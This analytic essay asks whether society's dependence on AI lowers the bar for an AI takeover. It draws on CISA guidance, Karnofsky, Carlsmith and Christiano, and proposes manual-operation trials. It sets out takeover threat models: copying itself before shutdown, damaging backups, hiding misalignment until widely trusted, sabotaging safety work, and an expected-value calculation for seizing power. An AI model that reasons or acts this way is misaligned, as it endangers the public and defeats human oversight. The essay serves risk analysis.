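In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare essential services for long disruptions. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, CISA tells operators to identify their most important customers, decide how much service those customers need, and plan to supply it safely for weeks to months without outside connections. It also tells them to assume that the internet and their suppliers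 may be unreliable, and to practice switching to manual work. In July CISA (2026) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published advice on isolating the most important equipment.

A water plant that could run disconnected for weeks would have little to fear from an AI system in a distant data center. But CI Fortify is non-binding guidance, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). Isolation also wouldn't help if the hostile AI ran on the plant's own computers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses this problem more directly, telling operators to supervise AI in industrial equipment and include it in their emergency plans.

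Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support their critical functions. But a bank can comply by planning to switch to another supplier, so the rule doesn't ensure that anyone could do the work without AI.

More than 370 organizations joined GridEx VIII, an exercise in which North American power companies and their partners rehearsed their response to attacks on the grid, SecurityWeek reported. Exercises like this can show whether the right people know whom to call. But the attacks are simulated and customers keep their electricity, so nobody finds out how long crews could run the real grid by hand.

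### Can people deal with the problem as it appears?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people can respond to a gradual loss of influence as it happens. They will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and powerful AI will be able to help them. If everyone is losing power, everyone will also have a strong reason to act. He therefore thinks it makes sense to leave much of the work until later.

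Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis could make a similar argument about dependence. If a town's operators got slower every year at running the plant by hand, the town could train more of them or build another water tower. Organizations sometimes restore skills they have let go. In 2015, for example, the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. It had dropped the lessons in the 1990s.

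Davidson doesn't apply the argument to hostile AI. He thinks that by the time an attempted takeover is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and he expects AI to help only if it isn't severely misaligned. But dependence can grow gradually even if an attempt to exploit it would be sudden, so people might have years to reduce it beforehand.

Whether they use those years depends on whether they notice the problem. Dependence can look harmless until something tests it, because AI often improves results while people are using it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, and a hospital that looked only at those results would have seen no reason to worry about their skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they did afterward without it. A council with a reliable water supply and falling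 costs may likewise see no reason to pay for operators it hasn't needed in years, and in a disempowerment spiral it might also be losing the ability to respond.

AI may also act too quickly for institutions to keep up. Davidson imagines future systems that think more than 100 times as fast as people, and so do over three months of thinking in a day. Germany treated the loss of Russian gas as an emergency, but it still took until December 2022, almost ten months after the invasion of Ukraine, to open its first terminal for liquefied gas. However, thinking faster wouldn't let a system drain a water tower faster than the pipes allow. Speed would help it most before people shut it down, when it might copy itself or damage backups. After that, the town's recovery would depend mainly on how quickly its own people could work.

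The AI that people need to fix a problem might be the one causing it. If a council asks the water plant's software to train new operators, the software could leave out what they need to know to replace it. The council could ask another provider's model, but that model might have the same flaw.

Davidson considers a related problem in AI research, where AI systems might work on making AI safer. If they are aligned enough to do this well, each improvement could help with the next. If they are badly misaligned, they might secretly sabotage the work. Systems between these extremes might care only about getting a good score and not try to hide their faults, and he thinks people would probably notice those faults. This is a good reason to expect people to correct mild misalignment, but not to expect them to correct deliberate deception.

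Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI's capabilities can grow faster than people's means of controlling it without control becoming inadequate, because people may have started with plenty of margin. Both sides could accept this. For dependence, the margin is the holding-out time minus the replacement time, and people could measure it.

### Timed trials without AI

A water company could switch off its AI at one plant for several days and record how much water the workers supplied at first and how quickly they improved. It could then compare the replacement time with how long the region's stocks would last. Repeating the trial every year as AI took over more of the work would show whether the margin was shrinking. Skeptics would have strong evidence if people in many industries kept replacing AI well within the time they could hold out. If the replacement time kept growing until people could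 no longer hold out that long, defenders would have good evidence that dependence makes threats more effective.

The trials would have to be realistic, so most of the staff should get no warning. If managers knew the date, they could put their best people on shift and refill the tanks. A one-day trial would show how well people started but not how quickly they improved. The logic puzzles suggest that results from normal work with AI can't replace these trials. Sánchez similarly recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI.

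A region could try running a few water plants by hand while the others covered any shortage, since no responsible government would leave a city without water for a test. But that wouldn't show whether the region had enough skilled people to run all its plants by hand at once. Several towns could check this by starting trials on the same morning, which would quickly reveal whether they were all counting on the same retired engineers.

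An ordinary trial would also measure how long it takes to replace an AI system that isn't resisting. In some trials, a team could play a hostile system by giving false readings or making a backup unusable. Replacement would probably take longer in these trials, and the difference would give a rough estimate of how much a hostile system could slow people down. The estimate might still be too low, since a capable AI could think of tricks the team hadn't.

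Before each trial, the company could ask its managers how long they expect the switch to take. Managers who guess too low might not prepare enough, while those who guess too high might give in to a threat they could have resisted.

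## Does dependence matter once AI is very capable?

Some people who think an AI takeover is likely doubt the lowered-threshold thesis because they expect AI to become so capable that it could take over whether or not society had relied on it. In that case, dependence adds little. For example, practice at running its water plant by hand would largely protect a town from software that threatened to cut off the water, but it might not protect the town from a system that could seize the plant, and much else, without threatening anyone.

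*What if AI is developed only slowly*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this view. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who say they are predicting "endpoints, not pathways". AI might spread through society over many years, but it would keep improving, and people couldn't improve themselves fast enough to keep up. Once some group of AI systems could take the planet's resources, the outcome would depend on whether any of them deeply cared about people.

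### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the foundation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued that AI wouldn't have to be much smarter than people to take over. In a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, he imagined AI systems that could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. To focus on whether they could overthrow humanity, he assumed they would work together to try, and left the question of why for later essays.

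He thought they could, largely because training a model takes far more computing than running it. In his example, training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, so the computing used for training could run a single copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

It could instead run 300 million copies for one year. That is equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power, which might quickly increase their number to billions.

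These figures are rough guesses about AI arriving around 2036. One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a company whose speculative project had just succeeded could probably raise as much money again.

He compared the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He agreed that people could make this harder for the AI by switching off the servers. But he thought that many copies would probably find somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps with human help, and build strength there until they could overpower everyone else.

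Karnofsky expected people to use AI throughout the economy by then, which would make a takeover easier, but he wrote that such wide use "isn't strictly necessary" for one. He thought a world with only a few human-level AI systems might be more dangerous in many ways. It would have plenty of spare computing power and few other AI systems competing for it, so a system that escaped human control could copy itself quickly. He quoted Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If they are right, a society that avoided dependence by using very little AI might not be safer.

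But most of Karnofsky's argument still involves dependence on AI. Somebody has to pay to run 300 million copies, presumably because they do useful work, and a society with that many AI workers would soon rely on them. The exception is the single system that escapes human control, which would have to be very good at obtaining computing power that nobody had given it. In either case, the AI would still need people to supply electricity and chips unless it was self-sufficient.

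### Balance of power and warning signs

Karnofsky answered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could overpower the rest. He thought the objection was a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI. But he argued that if AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to work with each other, what matters is the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity.

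That answer depends on cooperation between the systems, which Karnofsky had assumed. When a reader asked why powerful systems would cooperate if their goals differed even slightly, Karnofsky said there was no clear answer, but he thought cooperation was reasonably likely if companies had developed the systems in very similar ways. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that the difficulty of coordinating AI systems at different companies would create many of the obstacles to a takeover. He still thought people would be in a lot of trouble if almost all the systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

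Another objection is that people would see warning signs and stop a takeover early. Karnofsky expected some signs, but pointed out that revolutions and civil wars can start very suddenly once people see a chance to win together. A reader replied that people might unite against AI just as suddenly, since almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, whereas a civil war divides a country. The reader conceded that humanity has not always worked together well on global problems.

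A misaligned system may also give few warning signs. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that its best strategy might be to do nothing wrong for a long time, while people trusted it with more and more work and made it more capable. It would act only after reaching an extreme level of both capability and "economic penetration". This fits the lowered-threshold thesis better than his earlier essay does, because a system has no reason to wait for economic penetration unless that penetration would help it.

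Waiting is also risky for the system. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a newer model with different goals might replace it before it acts. Karnofsky agreed that this could give a misaligned system a deadline. He wanted people to add to this pressure by making faster progress on preventing misalignment.

### What an AI would weigh

Even a system that could take over might decide against it. Carlsmith's framework for this decision applies to AI that can make and carry out plans, considers seizing power, and cares about results far enough ahead for that power to be useful. Such a system would compare its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative.

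Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to leave the country and live under another name, and if she fails, she may go to prison. She may also hate lying and stealing, whatever the reward, and she may like the job she already has. A raise or better locks on the safe might be enough to deter her.

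Dependence could affect each part of an AI's decision:

- **Its chance of success.** Access it already has, and people's reluctance to switch it off, would make success more likely.
- **The value of success.** Carlsmith notes that a badly damaged world would be worth less to an AI that took it over. A system that already ran the power stations might be able to seize them intact. But if it needed help from the systems that ran everything else, it might have to share what it gained.
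- **What it would have to do.** Developers may have trained it to avoid lying or breaking into computers. A system that already has the passwords can skip those steps, although cutting off a town's water might go against its training too.
- **The cost of failure.** A council that can't do without its software might leave it running even after catching it, so the software would have less to lose. On the other hand, a system with a trusted position has more to lose than one that nobody uses.
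- **Its alternatives.** People who rely on an AI have good reason to keep it running, give it more computing power and perhaps pay attention to what it wants. Cooperation could therefore become more attractive to it.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continuing to work for people at 30. If it chooses the option with the higher expected value, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. If dependence raises that chance from 5 to 40 percent, the AI has a reason to try. But if dependence also raises the value of working for people from 30 to 50, the AI would need a chance above 50 percent, so it keeps working for people.

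So dependence could make a takeover easier but an attempt less likely. The second effect depends on the AI expecting the benefits of cooperation to continue. A system that expects a newer model to replace it next month has much less reason to wait. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that an AI would calculate averages this strictly.

Most of these considerations stop mattering if an AI can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI is unlikely to fail, and it can probably find a method that avoids whatever its training has made it reluctant to do. In the example, an AI with a 97 percent chance of success would attempt a takeover whether cooperation was worth 30 or 50. Even a slight preference for ruling the world might then be enough to make it try.

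### Weak, intermediate and very strong AI

The effect of dependence on an AI's chance of success may also vary with how capable the AI is. This table uses invented numbers.

| Capability of the AI | Chance of success with little dependence | Chance of success with heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 40% |
| Very strong | 97% | 99% |

Weak AI couldn't take over even if society depended on it. In another essay from Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives the example of early customer service systems and says the idea of them trying to defeat humanity "actually is" silly. A country that depended on such systems completely could suffer badly if they all broke down, but they couldn't plan a takeover. Very strong AI could take over without that dependence because it could get whatever access it needed. Intermediate AI might be able to use the passwords to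 a power grid but not steal them, so it would matter a great deal whether people had already handed them over.

Capability here means the combined capability of all the systems that act together. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, each only about as capable as a person, might count as very strong if they cooperated, but might be intermediate at most if they couldn't.

These skeptics can therefore accept that dependence would sometimes help an AI take over, as long as they believe that the intermediate range is narrow or that AI won't stay in it for long. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of attempting a takeover in each year it spends in this range. With the success rates in the table, the yearly chance of a successful takeover is 4 percent with heavy dependence and 0.5 percent with little. Over four years, those chances grow to about 15 percent and 2 percent. If AI gets through the range in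 three months, they are only about 1 percent and 0.1 percent, and after that a misaligned AI would probably win however much society depended on AI.

The AI systems of late 2026 are hard to place in the table. Some have broken into real companies' computers during tests, which no customer service chatbot of a few years ago could have done. But none of them could keep a power station or a chip plant running without people.

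### Why the intermediate range might matter most

People who worry about dependence can reply that AI will reach the intermediate range first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano criticized Yudkowsky's stories in which a single AI suddenly defeats everyone with extraordinary technology. He wrote that by the time such an AI exists, less capable systems will already have killed people in "more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research. If so, the first real opportunity for a takeover might come while AI still needs help from its surroundings, perhaps in a world like Christiano's, where AI already runs warehouses and investment firms.

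Carlsmith also doubts that the first superintelligent AI would necessarily be able to take over by itself. Slightly weaker systems would already have changed the world, for example by improving computer security, and some might be watching the new AI. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open.

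The intermediate range is also where precautions against dependence can do the most good. Manual pumps and a second water tower aren't needed against weak AI and wouldn't stop very strong AI. The only protection against very strong AI would be to have aligned it or not built it.

These precautions could give people more time for other work. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly improve people's defenses but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. In the "spicy zone" beyond it, AI could disempower humanity, and people are counting on it to choose not to. Better precautions make the sweet spot larger, but if the lowered-threshold thesis is right, dependence makes it smaller, because AI reaches the spicy zone at a lower level of capability.

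The sweet spot could be valuable even if it were short. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky thinks a few months with roughly human-level AI could provide millions of person-years of work on safety. By his earlier estimate of 300 million copies, one month would provide 25 million person-years. He thinks making takeover very hard at this stage would put people in a better position to get that work done.

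However, using AI for safety is also a kind of dependence, since the AI inspectors might join the systems they are inspecting. Carlsmith suggests giving some of this work to AI that doesn't make long-term plans, since checking code rarely requires them. Reducing the most dangerous kinds of dependence also doesn't have to mean using less AI for everything. A town could use AI heavily to look for security flaws while keeping people who can run the water plant.

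### How long AI might stay there

This reply is weaker if AI passes through the intermediate range quickly. Carlsmith worries that this sweet spot may pass too fast to matter, or may not exist. Christiano, despite his disagreements with Yudkowsky, doesn't expect a strong technical obstacle around the human level. He wrote in 2022 that AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

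Christiano also gave what may be the most direct estimate of how much dependence matters. He thought letting AI control weapons might well speed up an AI coup. But he guessed that less than a year separated a world where AI controls everything, including armed robots, from one where it only does research and development. Such a short gap supports the skeptics, although the extra months might be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe.

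AI progress sped up before 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted results that the researchers had held back, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Another measure, METR's *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, reported that the time horizon of recent models had been doubling about every three and a half months, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months. It forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing.

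If the intermediate range covered a hundredfold increase in time horizon, AI would get through it in just under two years at the faster pace and almost four at the slower one. But nobody knows how large an increase it covers, or whether time horizon is the right measure. A model that can finish a month-long programming job may be no better than earlier models at dealing with a broken pump.

AI could shorten the intermediate range further by speeding up AI research. METR (2026) cites researchers' own estimates that AI has made them about two to four times as productive, but the original reports recommend a lot of caution about these estimates, and a reliable experiment is very difficult to run. Even an accurate estimate of individual productivity wouldn't show how much faster research is progressing overall. If AI made half of a project four times as fast and left the other half unchanged,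 the whole project would be only 1.6 times as fast. This may help explain why Google found no significant overall acceleration in its own research.

Fast progress might also leave less time for dependence to build up. Councils take years to approve new equipment, and a town that had barely started using AI when very capable systems arrived wouldn't depend on it.

But a society can come to depend on weak AI and then get stronger AI as an update, since customers often move to their provider's newer models. A town might not replace its water plant's engineers when they retire, because the AI running the plant is reliable and too limited to be dangerous. If the provider later replaces that model with a much more capable one, the new model will get the same passwords, and the town will no longer have the engineers.
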